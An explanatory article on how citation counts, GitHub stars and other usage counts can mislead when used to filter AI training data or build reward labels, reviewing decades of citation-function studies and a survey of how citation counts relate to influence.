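# When usage counts mislead as a signal of value in AI training data and reward

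## What a usage count measures and how it can mislead

A usage count is the number of times people have cited, linked to, starred, copied, clicked on or voted for an item such as a scientific paper, a web page, a piece of software or a chatbot's answer. Counts are easy to collect, exist for millions of items, and usually reflect people's choices, so AI developers use them as a stand-in for value, both when choosing training text and when deciding which outputs to reward.

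In training text, the simplest example is a popularity filter, which keeps or drops data according to a usage count. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) tried one that kept only code from GitHub projects with at least five stars. GitHub is the main site for sharing open-source software, and its users star projects to bookmark them or show appreciation. For reward, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) took pairs of papers from the same field and period, labelled the more cited paper in each pair as the better one, and trained a model on those labels to judge research ideas. Both treated how often people had used something as a measure of how good it was.

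### Pretraining, curation and reward

A language model begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the quantity to minimise as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. This penalty is close to zero when the probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. Pretraining alone produces a system that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it outputs George W. Bush and then text about internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

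Data curation means choosing the pretraining text. Curators remove documents, keep one copy from each group of near-identical pages, and sometimes upsample a document, which means repeating it so the model sees it more often. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the goal as finding a subset of a large web crawl that gives a better model. The direct test is to train a model on the subset and score it on benchmarks such as general-knowledge questions. Each test requires a training run, so a sign of quality that takes less compute would be useful.

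Rewards come after pretraining. A preference pair is two items with a label that says which is better. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which takes in an output and returns a score. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that item A beats item B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A two-point lead therefore means an 88% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. Each label records only which item won, not why. If the winner won because more people had heard of it, the reward model learns to recognise features of well-known items.

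The last step is reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses with the reward signals, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, where training optimises the score so heavily that it stops tracking what developers wanted. A bad popularity filter loses some good text, but training on a bad reward pushes the model towards responses that the reward wrongly rates highly.

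### A simple model of count and value

What follows is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A count is the product of two things:

count = exposure × chance of use given exposure

Exposure is the number of people who had the chance to use an item, whatever its merit. An item's value is the total worth of all its uses. In the simplest version, each use is worth 1 if it matters and 0 if it doesn't, so the value equals the usage count times the share of uses that matter.

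| | Exposure | Chance of use | Count | Share of uses that matter | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Item B | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | 50% | 60 |

A developer who ranks by count picks A, even though B is more valuable, and a filter with a threshold anywhere between 121 and 1,000 uses removes B. The people who came across B were also twice as likely to use it, but its count is lower because so few people came across it.

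A has about 8.3 times as many uses as B, but the share of its uses that matter is ten times smaller, so A is worth less. Ranking by count is safe as long as the share of uses that matter does not fall by a larger factor than the count rises. If 7% of A's uses had mattered, A would have been worth 70 and the count would have ranked the two correctly; the break-even point is 6%. Even when nearly all the uses of a popular item are trivial, the count may still rank it correctly, provided that the uses of less popular items are not much better. Finding out whether this condition holds for citations, stars or links requires looking at the uses themselves.

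A large gap between two items' counts is a more reliable sign of a difference in value than a small one. If the share of uses that matter never differs between two items by more than a factor of ten, then an item with more than ten times the uses always has the higher value. This reasoning supports discarding pairs with close counts, as Tong and colleagues do and as developers often do when they build preference pairs from counts.

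A count that ranks two items correctly is enough for a preference pair, but it can still mislead a developer who uses the size of the count. Suppose 10% of A's uses matter, so A is worth 100 against B's 60. The count now ranks them correctly, but A has 8.3 times B's count and is worth only 1.7 times as much. Upsampling in proportion to the count would show A to the model five times too often relative to B.

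### Where the error comes from

Unequal exposure raises some counts for reasons unrelated to merit. An older paper has had more years to collect citations, and a paper in a large field has more potential citers. Popularity also brings exposure. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured that effect in an online music market with 48 songs by unknown bands and 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were randomly assigned to eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Each world's counts started from zero.

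The eight worlds had the same songs and interchangeable audiences, but they produced different hits. Downloads were more unequal in every world than among people who chose without seeing counts, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between groups of independent choosers. Both effects were larger in the experiment that listed songs in order of popularity than in the one that placed them at random in a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. "Best" here means most downloaded by people who could not see what others had done, so the measure of quality is itself a count, taken without social influence. The experiments show how far visible popularity can move a count away from that measure, but they don't test how well the measure captures quality.

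Field normalisation compares an item's count only with those of items of the same field and age. This removes differences caused by field size and time, but it does not correct for an early lead that attracted further use.

A genuine use can also matter very little. Citing a famous paper in an opening sentence to introduce the topic adds as much to its count as building a whole experiment on it. Researchers who study citations call the first kind perfunctory, meaning that it acknowledges earlier work the citing paper doesn't depend on. The equivalent for links is in the footer of almost any website, which links to pages such as a login page or a social network. Item A in the table has this problem. Its users are genuine, but 950 of its 1,000 uses did not matter. Collecting more data would not help, because the perfunctory uses would grow along with the others. The remedy is to find out what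 each use was for and weight it accordingly.

People who press a thumbs-up button are a self-selected part of an audience, and their tastes may differ from everyone else's. Other votes are for sale. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) identifies 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 18,617 repositories (GitHub's term for projects), using public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024. The detection tool looks for accounts that star one project and then go inactive, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same projects within the same short window, as they would if a seller had promised delivery by a certain date. Tested on a known malware campaign, it caught 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts, so it misses some fakes, and it presumably flags some honest users too.

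The suspected fakes make up less than 2% of the 326 million GitHub stars on record, but it matters which projects receive them. Merchants usually sell stars in batches of 50 or 100, so one purchase lifts an unknown project over any low threshold. Most of the fake stars went to short-lived repositories that tricked visitors into running malware. One of these had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake, and its code stole cryptocurrency. Hao He and colleagues open their paper with the social scientist Donald T. Campbell's remark that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. If AI developers begin to filter or reward by a count, they add to that pressure.

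Saturation is specific to training. A model that has trained on a common passage thousands of times predicts it almost perfectly, so pretraining has almost nothing left to correct. In the loss that Lambert describes, a token to which the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, while one at 99% adds 0.01. Another copy of a common item therefore teaches the model little, however useful the item is. Ben Allal and colleagues found modest evidence of this in code. After an initial removal of near-duplicate files, they applied a stricter rule that removed another 16–20% of files, and their models' scores on programming problems rose by 1–4%. Results were mixed on a different test, which involved filling in a missing line.

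Saturation also exposes a limit of the simple model above. A document's value for training depends on what else the AI model has been trained on, but adding up uses treats each item's value as independent of the others.

### Important in what sense

Whether a count misleads depends on what a developer hoped to find with it, and "important" covers at least three different things.

One sense of importance is influence on later work, meaning that later research would have gone differently without the paper. An influential citation is one that points to work which shaped a core part of the citing paper, as judged by that paper's authors, by annotators or by a classifier. Tong and colleagues instead define a paper's potential impact as the total citations it can expect to receive over all future years. This definition leaves out the objection that many citations mean little, because even perfunctory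 citations are part of the impact. Under it, a citation count can mislead only by chance or because someone reads it too early. Tong and colleagues do call citations an imperfect form of feedback, but chiefly because some papers become influential late.

Usefulness to a person differs from influence, since a page can solve a reader's problem without influencing any later work. It also differs from what people say they like. OpenAI's list of what it considers when setting rewards asks separately whether answers are helpful and whether users like them, which is sensible because people can enjoy an answer that does them no good.

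In the sense furthest from ordinary judgement, a document is important if training on it improves the model's abilities. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) says that "high-quality" has no clear definition for pretraining data, although people commonly apply it to Wikipedia, books, patents and peer-reviewed articles. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) found that selecting data for its similarity to such sources may do no better than random selection, or even do worse. The paper's own method starts from a set of target tasks, estimates how the training examples affect the model's predictions on those tasks, and picks the subset that should help most. The data it selected helped as much as roughly doubling the compute under the methods it was compared with.

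That result complicates judging a count by training a model on the items it selects, because a test of one kind of value is weak evidence about the others. Items kept by a filter on stars or links may be excellent by a programmer's or a reader's standards even if training on them makes a model worse, and they need not be influential or well made if it makes the model better.

Routine items can still be valuable. A unit-conversion table or a standard statistics package helps many people a little, and the total benefit can be large. In the terms of the table above, an item with 100,000 uses of which only 1% matter is worth 1,000, about nine times as much as A and B together. Ranking by count would correctly put that item first. A developer who wants a model that helps people with everyday work should want the item in the training data, though probably not 100,000 copies of it.

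## Fifty years of sorting citations by function

Citations are the easiest kind of use to examine one at a time, because each has text around it. A reader can judge from that text whether the citing paper relied on the cited work or only mentioned it. Researchers have been making these judgments since the 1970s, and their tallies are the closest thing to a measurement of the share of uses that matter, which the example of items A and B assumed.

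### The first schemes

When Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan published *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* in 1975, people were already using citation counts to measure the accomplishments of scientists, institutions and countries, and critics were calling the measure ambiguous. In 1965 Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexing, had listed 15 reasons for citing a paper, including paying homage to pioneers. In 1968 the physicist John Ziman had put many citations down to "politeness, policy or piety", meaning politeness towards powerful rivals, name-dropping, and loyalty to friends and superiors.

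Moravcsik and Murugesan asked four questions about each citation:

- Did the citing paper take a theory from the cited work, or a technique?
- Does the citing paper build on the cited work, or offer an alternative to it?
- Does a reader need the cited work to understand the citing paper, or is the citation a general acknowledgement?
- Does the citing paper confirm the cited findings, or dispute them?

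They called general acknowledgements perfunctory, and 40% of their citations were of that kind. In 2006 Teufel, Siddharthan and Tidhar, in *An annotation scheme for citation function*, took this figure as further reason to doubt citation counting. But up to 60% of the citations were still ones a reader needed, a much larger share than later researchers found to be influential. Most of that gap probably comes from asking what a reader needs rather than what influenced the paper. A reader may have to look up a cited definition to follow a paper even if the cited work had no influence on its results.

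Ina Spiegel-Rösing published a longer list in 1977, with 13 categories, and allowed a citation to fall under several. She examined 2,309 citations. About 80% substantiated a statement or pointed to further information, 6% covered the history or current state of the research question, and 5% supplied data for comparison. The 80% figure is a poor measure of how much the citing papers depended on the cited work, because the category includes both crucial evidence and passing "see also" references.

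Both studies found few citations that criticised the cited work. MacRoberts and MacRoberts argued in 1984 that authors hide criticism behind insincere praise because open criticism is politically risky. Classifying citations by their wording would therefore undercount criticism.

These early tallies usually relied on one researcher's reading of a small sample, with no check that a second reader would agree. Moravcsik and Murugesan were a partial exception. Their follow-up paper, *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties* (Murugesan and Moravcsik, 1978), reports tests of whether their classification was reproducible, as well as differences between specialties within theoretical physics.

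### Written rules and measured agreement

Teufel and her colleagues were computational linguists who wanted a search tool that would show how papers relate to each other. They adapted Spiegel-Rösing's list into 12 functions, required exactly one for each citation, and wrote 25 pages of guidelines with about 150 rules. Their main rule was that annotators could assign a function only if the text signaled it explicitly, with a phrase such as "better" or "used by us", which they had to type in as evidence. Annotators could not rely on what they knew about the field or the authors.

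The three authors then separately labelled 548 citations in 26 conference papers on computational linguistics. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. One category was so common that random labelling in the same proportions would produce agreement on about 42% of citations. The overall kappa of 0.72 therefore means that two annotators gave the same label roughly 84% of the time.

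| Function of the citation | Share of citations | Kappa, this function against all others |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral description, or no clear signal | 62.7% | 0.74 |
| Citing paper uses the work's tools, data or methods | 15.8% | 0.76 |
| Contrast in goals or methods | 3.9% | 0.77 |
| Similar to the citing paper's own work | 3.8% | 0.65 |
| Points out a weakness | 3.1% | 0.52 |
| Contrast between two cited works | 2.9% | 0.55 |
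| Motivates the citing paper | 2.2% | 0.79 |
| Citing paper adapts the work's tools, data or methods | 1.6% | 0.55 |
| Starting point of the citing paper | 1.5% | 0.41 |
| The two works support each other | 1.1% | 0.27 |
| Citing paper's own work is better | 1.0% | 0.46 |
| Neutral comparison of results | 0.8% | 0.75 |

Starting points are the citation function closest to influence on later work, and the annotators agreed on them less than on any other function except mutual support. Teufel and colleagues attribute this to the subjective choice annotators had to make between citing authors who took one part from an earlier paper and those who see themselves as working in its framework. The agreement figure for starting points also rests on only about eight citations.

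The neutral row includes truly neutral descriptions, functions missing from the list, and every citation whose purpose was unclear from the text, so 62.7% is not the share of citations that are perfunctory. Some borrowing was also labeled as neutral or as similarity. For example, the annotators found sentences saying that an earlier paper had used "the same test" without acknowledging that paper as the source. Most disagreements were between the neutral label and a more informative one, which is why merging the 12 functions into four groups raised kappa only to 0.76.

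### Larger samples

Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, in *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames* (2018), wanted to label a whole field, and rare categories make that hard. They cut the list to six functions:

- Background: the cited paper gives relevant information about the subject.
- Motivation: it shows why the data, goal or method is needed.
- Uses: the citing paper uses its data or methods.
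- Extension: the citing paper extends its data or methods.
- Comparison or contrast: the citing paper notes a similarity or difference.
- Future: the cited paper is a possible avenue for later work.

Two trained annotators with expertise in language processing labelled every citation, seeing more of the surrounding text than just the citing sentence. They then settled their disagreements. The paper's description of the process includes no agreement score. Of the 1,969 labelled citations, 1,021 (52%) were background, 365 (19%) uses, 344 (17%) comparison or contrast, 98 (5%) motivation, 73 (4%) extension and 68 (3%) future.

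Those percentages don't show how often each function naturally occurs, because only 1,436 of the citations came from a random sample, of 52 papers. The team found the other 533 by searching for words such as "future" to collect more examples of the rare functions. The background share in the random sample is therefore probably above 52%, and it can't exceed 71%, the share if all 1,021 background citations came from that sample.

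An earlier version of the study, *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), also had annotators mark whether each citation was essential to understanding the citing paper's contribution or only positioned the paper among related work. About 26% were essential. This label overlapped heavily with the function label, since 98% of uses and no background citations were essential. But 23% of comparisons were also essential, and a function label alone would miss those.

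The largest of these datasets is SciCite, which Cohan, Ammar and colleagues built from 6,627 papers in computer science and medicine for *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (2019). It sorts 11,020 citations into only three functions: background (58%), method (29%) and comparison of results (13%). Most of the labels came from 850 crowd workers, who judged one extracted passage at a time. The team dropped workers who scored below 75% on test questions and collected nearly four judgements per passage on average. A trained expert relabelled 100 of the passages and agreed with the crowd on 86% of them.

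Two design choices make citations look easier to classify in SciCite than they are in practice. Cohan and colleagues discarded passages on which the workers agreed too little, so the hard cases are missing. They also merged motivation, extension and future work into background, since they considered those categories rare and mostly used to give context. That was sensible for helping people and machines navigate papers. But it is awkward for a developer looking for influential work, because a paper that others extended can be put in the same category as one they mentioned in passing.

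### Four citations in one paragraph

The following paragraph and everyone in it are invented.

> Hospitals increasingly use software to sort chest X-rays by urgency (Adeyemi 2015). Such software often fails when a hospital replaces its scanner (Brandt 2019), so we test ours on images from three scanners. We start from the lung-outlining tool of Castellano (2020), which we retrain on our own images. Our software is as accurate as the system of Dube (2021) but needs a tenth as many labelled images.

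A citation index adds one to the count of each of the four papers. The schemes sort them like this:

| Citation | Six functions | Also defensible | Twelve functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | Background | None | Neutral | Background |
| Brandt | Motivation | Background | Motivation | Background |
| Castellano | Extension | Uses | Adapted, or starting point | Method |
| Dube | Comparison or contrast | None | Own work is better | Result comparison |

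Only the Adeyemi citation is easy to classify. The Brandt citation counts as motivation because of the word "so". If the sentence had ended after the citation and the next had begun with "We test ours", an annotator who saw only the citing sentence would have chosen background.

With Castellano, the annotator has to decide whether retraining a tool on new images extends it or just uses it. The published definitions don't settle that, so a team would have to make up a rule and apply it consistently. Under the 12-function scheme, the phrase "start from" also suggests a starting point, and Teufel's annotators had trouble agreeing on those.

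The citation to Dube is easy to label, but its importance is harder to judge. If the invented paper's main achievement is matching Dube's accuracy with a tenth of the images, the result means little without Dube's accuracy as the target. A reader who counts only use and extension as influential finds one influential citation in four, while a reader who counts whatever was essential finds two, even though the function labels are the same.

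And the authors may know something that no annotator could find on the page. Perhaps they planned the whole study after reading Brandt.

### Why the shares disagree

Pride and Knoth (2017), in *Incidental or influential?*, reviewed a decade of attempts to detect influential citations automatically. They noted that studies with human annotators had found broadly similar shares of influential citations (10.3%, 14.3% and 17.9%), and concluded that only a small percentage of citations are influential. Their conclusion holds up reasonably well, but the three figures come from different questions.

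The 10.3% is from Zhu and colleagues, who had 40 researchers judge the references in 100 of their own papers. The 14.3% is from a set of 465 pairs of citing and cited papers in computational linguistics. Two experts counted a citation as influential if the citing paper used or extended the cited work, and they marked 69 pairs, which is 14.8%, not 14.3%. The 17.9% is from Teufel and colleagues, who did not classify citations by influence. The closest categories in their table are use, adaptation and starting point, which together make up 18.9% by their own count.

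Part of the spread comes from what each team counted. In the 465 pairs, a cited paper counts once, however often the citing paper mentions it. Teufel's team counted every mention in the running text. Suppose a paper has 20 references and relies on two of them, which it mentions four times each, while it mentions the other 18 once each. Then 10% of its references are influential, but 8 of its 26 mentions, or 31%, are of influential work. Real papers also tend to mention influential references more often. Pride and Knoth found a correlation of 0.28 between the number of mentions and the experts' judgement of influence, and Zhu and colleagues had earlier found 0.33.

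The results also depend on who judges the citations. The researchers in Zhu's study showed almost no tendency to rate their own earlier papers as influential (a correlation of 0.02), while independent experts did lean toward rating self-citations as influential (0.13). Pride and Knoth suggest that authors may be shy about naming themselves, which would make the share of citations they judge influential somewhat low. But authors also know about debts they didn't mention in the text, which raises that share.

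The effect of field is harder to isolate, because no two of these teams used the same scheme and annotators on different fields. Papers in computer science and medicine cite many tools and datasets, which would help explain why 29% of the citations in SciCite are labeled "method". But the short passages given to the crowd workers and SciCite's merged categories could also have affected that share.

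| Scheme | Material | Who judged | Largest category | Use or extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 functions, 2006 | 548 mentions, computational linguistics | The scheme's three authors | Neutral, 62.7% | 18.9% |
| 6 functions, 2018 | 1,969 mentions, computational linguistics, rare functions oversampled | Two trained annotators | Background, 52% | 22% |
| 3 functions, 2019 | 11,020 passages, computer science and medicine | Crowd workers and one expert | Background, 58% | 29% (method only) |

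In all three, more than half of the citations go to background or neutral description. Between a tenth and just under a third involve use, extension or influence, depending on the definition, and criticism is rare wherever anyone looked for it. So a citation count mostly measures mentions that give context. Beyond that, no single percentage is very reliable, so developers have no constant "influential share" by which to multiply citation counts.

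The average share of uses that matter can't show whether counts rank papers wrongly. In the simple model, ranking by count fails when that share falls faster than the count rises, and an average of 15% could include one paper at 5% and another at 50%. A survey of 9,380 authors has since examined whether much-cited papers have lower shares than little-cited ones.

### From cue phrases to language models

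Hand-labelling covers at most a few thousand citations, while citation indexes hold many millions. Weighting citations by function at that scale therefore requires software to classify them.

Teufel, Siddharthan and Tidhar, in *Automatic classification of citation function* (2006), built an early classifier from cue phrases, stock wordings that authors use to discuss their own and other people's research. For each citation, the program recorded which of 1,762 cue phrases occurred nearby, whether the subject of the sentence was the citing authors or someone else, what kind of verb followed, the tense, the position in the paper, and whether it was a self-citation. It then assigned a label based on the three most similar citations in a hand-labelled set. On 2,829 citations, it matched the human label 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57.

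The 77% score overstates how well the program did, since labelling everything neutral would have scored about 63%. The program found 92% of the neutral citations but only 46% of the starting points and 27% of the adaptations. Some errors came from strong cues in the wrong place. In one passage the authors reported beating an earlier paper's score, but the program labelled the citation as use because the previous sentence contained a strong cue for use.

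For this reason researchers now report macro-F1. F1 combines precision (how many of the assigned labels are right) and recall (how many of the true cases the program found). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all functions, so a rare function counts as much as a common one. In tests by Jurgens and colleagues, a program that labelled every citation "background" scored 0.09, and their own classifier scored 0.53. The classifier combined 2,500 decision trees with thousands of wording patterns, most of them extracted automatically from labelled examples. They used it to label 134,127 citations in more than 20,000 papers.

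Cohan and colleagues replaced the hand-built features with a neural network that processed the words around a citation in both directions. While training it to classify citations, they also trained it to predict the title of the section a citation came from and whether a sentence needed a citation. Published papers already contain the labels for both side tasks, so the team had tens of thousands of extra examples. On ACL-ARC, the benchmark made from the Jurgens data, the side tasks raised macro-F1 from 0.52 to 0.63, and better word representations raised it to 0.68.

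Most later systems start from a model that someone has already pretrained on a large body of text, often scientific text, and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on labelled citations. With a large language model a developer can skip that step and describe the task in a prompt, with or without a few worked examples. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, tested both approaches and collected the scores of others:

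| System | ACL-ARC (six functions) | SciCite (three functions) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built features, 2018 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Neural network with side tasks, 2019 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted, 2025 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned, 2025 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| CiteFusion, several fine-tuned models combined, 2025 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Falcon 7B, fine-tuned, 2026 | 0.73 | not reported |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted, 2026 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
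| SPECTER, fine-tuned, 2026 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The gpt-oss-20b and SPECTER scores come from Bezerra and Amancio's own runs on a subset of each test set, 92 citations for ACL-ARC and 1,466 for SciCite. ACL-ARC is so small that retraining the same SPECTER model with five random seeds gave scores from 0.64 to 0.76, a range wider than most of the differences in that column. The prompted models are also small, with 8 to 20 billion parameters and published weights. The study left out commercial models, the strongest of which may well do better.

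In their main experiment, Bezerra and Amancio tested how well eight language models could classify citations without the citing sentence. They compared four inputs: the sentence alone, the sentence with both papers' abstracts and author lists, only the abstracts, and only the author lists. If a paper's function were mostly fixed, with toolkits cited for use and surveys for background, the abstracts should have been enough. With no worked examples, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.62 on ACL-ARC from the sentence, 0.20 from the abstracts and 0.15 from the author lists. On SciCite the scores were 0.74, 0.43 and 0.35. For all eight models on both benchmarks, the better of the two inputs with the sentence beat the better of the two without it. Adding the abstracts and author lists to the sentence gave no consistent gain.

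This matters because titles, abstracts and author lists are much easier to collect at scale than citing sentences. Collecting citing sentences requires obtaining the full text and extracting the citations from it, which introduces errors. When Pride and Knoth checked a widely used extraction tool by hand, it found the right number of citations in only 40% of cases.

Even the whole citing sentence is sometimes not enough to identify a citation's function. Jurgens and colleagues give the example of a sentence that describes ImageNet, a large image database, and cites its paper. Read alone, the citation looks like background, but the sentence before it says that the citing paper's new dataset maps German nouns to ImageNet, so the function is use. Teufel had found earlier that 69% of 600 sentences stating a contrast with other work did not contain the citation, which appeared in a preceding sentence.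 Yet when Cohan's team gave their network more of the surrounding text, its scores fell sharply, probably because most of the extra text was irrelevant.

Many of the remaining errors label other kinds of citation as background. Pooled over its runs on the citing sentence alone, gpt-oss-20b labelled 30% of SciCite's method citations as background. On ACL-ARC it labelled 43 of 80 comparisons as background and got only 5 of 16 extensions right. SciCite also flags some citations as key to the citing paper's argument, and the eight models together labelled 64% of those correctly, against 71% of the others. A program like this makes a literature look more routine than it is, and it is less accurate on the citations that matter most to someone looking for important work.

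## Are the most-cited papers the most influential?

The most-cited papers are a good place to look for errors in ranking by citation count, because their counts are huge and the papers are well known.

### The papers at the top

The most cited paper describes a way to measure how much protein a solution contains. Oliver Lowry and three colleagues published it in 1951, and by January 2004 it had 275,669 citations. Kresge, Simoni and Hill (2005) recount in *The Most Highly Cited Paper in Publishing History* that Lowry was in no hurry to publish. He gave the method to anyone who wanted it, until a fellow researcher, Earl Sutherland, complained of being tired of referring to "an unpublished method of Lowry". So the paper exists partly because other researchers needed something to cite.

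Researchers kept citing Lowry's paper on measuring protein after more sensitive methods appeared. In *The 4 Most Cited Papers*, Pendlebury put its total at over 180,000 citations by the end of 1987, with 10,000 more each year. Lowry did not consider it his most important paper, according to lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh.

In 2014 the journal *Nature* listed the 100 most cited papers, with counts from about 12,000 to 305,000. Most, like Lowry's, describe biological and biochemical techniques, as Nassi-Calò (2014) notes in *Paper investigates*, and others cover statistics, crystallography and software for comparing genetic sequences. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA had about 5,000 citations, and the 1985 paper that reported the hole in the ozone layer had 1,871, far too few to make the list.

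AcaWiki's *The top 100 papers* gives another reason, besides differences in age and field, why a list of the most-cited papers is a poor guide to importance. Important discoveries become textbook knowledge, and people stop citing them. A biologist who mentions the double helix today doesn't need to cite the paper that proposed it, but one who measures protein with Lowry's method usually cites Lowry.

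Field normalisation does not correct for this. The protein assay and double helix papers are both in biochemistry and were published two years apart. A developer who built a preference pair from them would label the assay paper as better because it has about 60 times as many citations. Tong and colleagues compare papers only within the same field and period and discard pairs with close counts, but this pair would pass both tests unless the developer defined fields very narrowly.

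*Nature* published a similar analysis of newer work, *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (Pearson, Ledford and colleagues, 2025), which lists the 25 most-cited papers published since 2000. The first is a 2016 Microsoft paper on residual learning, a technique that makes very deep neural networks easier to train, and the second is a 2001 guide to analysing gene-expression data. Research software, cancer statistics and a standard for reporting systematic reviews also rank highly. Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century* notes that mRNA vaccines, CRISPR gene editing and gravitational waves are all missing from the list.

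Citation counts vary by database. The five databases used in the analysis gave the residual learning paper between 103,756 and 254,074 citations. If one paper has less than about two and a half times as many citations as another, the difference may therefore reflect the database as much as the papers.

The top of the ranking is harder to dismiss as routine because it includes two AI papers that changed their field. According to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, ranked seventh. The paper on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current wave of deep learning, ranked eighth. Both are methods papers, like Lowry's. Rankings within a single field can also include a wider mix of work. The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers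 from the past 30 years?* (2025) lists prizewinning work on painkillers, ion channels and a brain region that responds to faces alongside technical advances.

The most-cited papers on these lists tend to describe methods rather than discoveries. We can't tell from the lists how much the methods influenced the people who cited them, because that requires asking those people.

### Asking the people who cited

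In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published papers in 2015. They started with papers from 2000, 2005 and 2010 in 15 fields, ranging from oncology to linguistics. Within each field and year, they ranked the papers by citations and drew five at random from every percentile, so that obscure and famous papers were both well represented. For each paper drawn, they picked up to five 2015 papers that cited it and emailed the corresponding authors.

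Of 63,049 people contacted, 9,380 completed the survey. Most answered questions about two of their own references, which gave 17,154 references in all. The main question was how much the reference had influenced the research choices in the respondent's paper, with five possible answers:

- Very minor: the paper would have been very similar without it.
- Minor: it influenced a small part, such as a few sentences in the discussion.
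- Moderate: it influenced an important part, such as an additional analysis.
- Major: it influenced a core part, such as the choice of theory or method.
- Very major: it motivated the whole project.

Excluding citations to the respondents' own work, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that 54% of references had minor or very minor influence and 17.6% had major or very major influence. The latter figure is within the range that outside annotators had found by reading citations.

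The share of a paper's citations that are influential could plausibly fall or rise as its citation count grows. Authors may cite famous papers for show, since an established name lends weight to a claim, which would lower the share. They may also read famous papers more carefully because they expect them to be good, which would raise it.

The odds that a respondent rated a reference as a major influence were about 1.4 times higher for each tenfold increase in its citations. This estimate comes from a statistical model that compared references cited by the same person, which removes differences in how generously people use the word "major". The model also adjusted for the respondent's expertise in the topic and for whether a co-author had added the reference.

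| Citations the reference already had | Chance that a citation reflects major influence | Citations of major influence at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 8.5% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 11.6% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 15.6% | 156 |
| 10,000 | 20.6% | 2,060 |

The chances for 1, 1,000 and 10,000 citations are published, and those for 10 and 100 follow from the published slope. The last column comes from simple multiplication and is slightly too high, because a paper's early citations arrived when its count was still low. The percentages are lower than the survey's overall 17.6% would suggest, probably because they describe a typical respondent, while a minority of people rate many references as major. The ratios between rows are more informative than the values themselves.

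The share of citations that reflect major influence rises with a paper's citation count, so ranking papers by count is right on average, and the counts understate how far the most cited papers lead in influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues compare one paper with 1,000 citations to 100 papers with 10 citations each. At the rates in the table, the single paper has about 156 citations of major influence, and the hundred papers have about 85 in total.

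The rise in influence makes little difference for most papers. Half of the references in the sample had 20 citations or fewer, and three-quarters had 48 or fewer. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe influence as broadly similar in many fields for papers with up to about 100 citations, and Eamon Duede, a co-author, writes that it rises sharply only for papers with counts in the high hundreds and thousands. The estimate for 10,000 citations therefore depends on a small number of references and on the assumed shape of the curve.

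Individual citations also vary a lot around these averages. In the data behind an earlier version of the study, *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020), the plain correlation between a reference's citation count (on a log scale) and its influence rating is 0.046, close to zero. A high count is therefore a poor guide to how much a paper influenced any one work that cites it. Total influence can still follow the count closely, because counts differ by factors of thousands and the average share differs by a factor of about three.

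It is still unclear whether individual papers differ enough from the average to reverse a ranking. Measuring one paper's share takes many responses about that paper, and the survey collected fewer than one per sampled paper on average. Its results rule out a general tendency for famous papers to attract empty citations, but there could still be many exceptions.

### Does a high count create influence?

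Highly cited papers might be influential because they are better, or because people treat them as better once they have a high count. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested part of this with an experiment inside the survey. They showed a random 15% of respondents the reference's true citation count and its rank among papers from the same field and year. All respondents then rated the reference's quality as a percentile, where 50 meant a typical paper in the field.

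Showing the citation count lowered the ratings of references in the less cited half but barely changed the ratings of those in the more cited half. In the less cited half, ratings fell by 2.9 points for overall quality, 3.6 for significance, 3.7 for novelty and 4.9 for generalisability. Validity ratings fell by 2.1 points, which could be chance.

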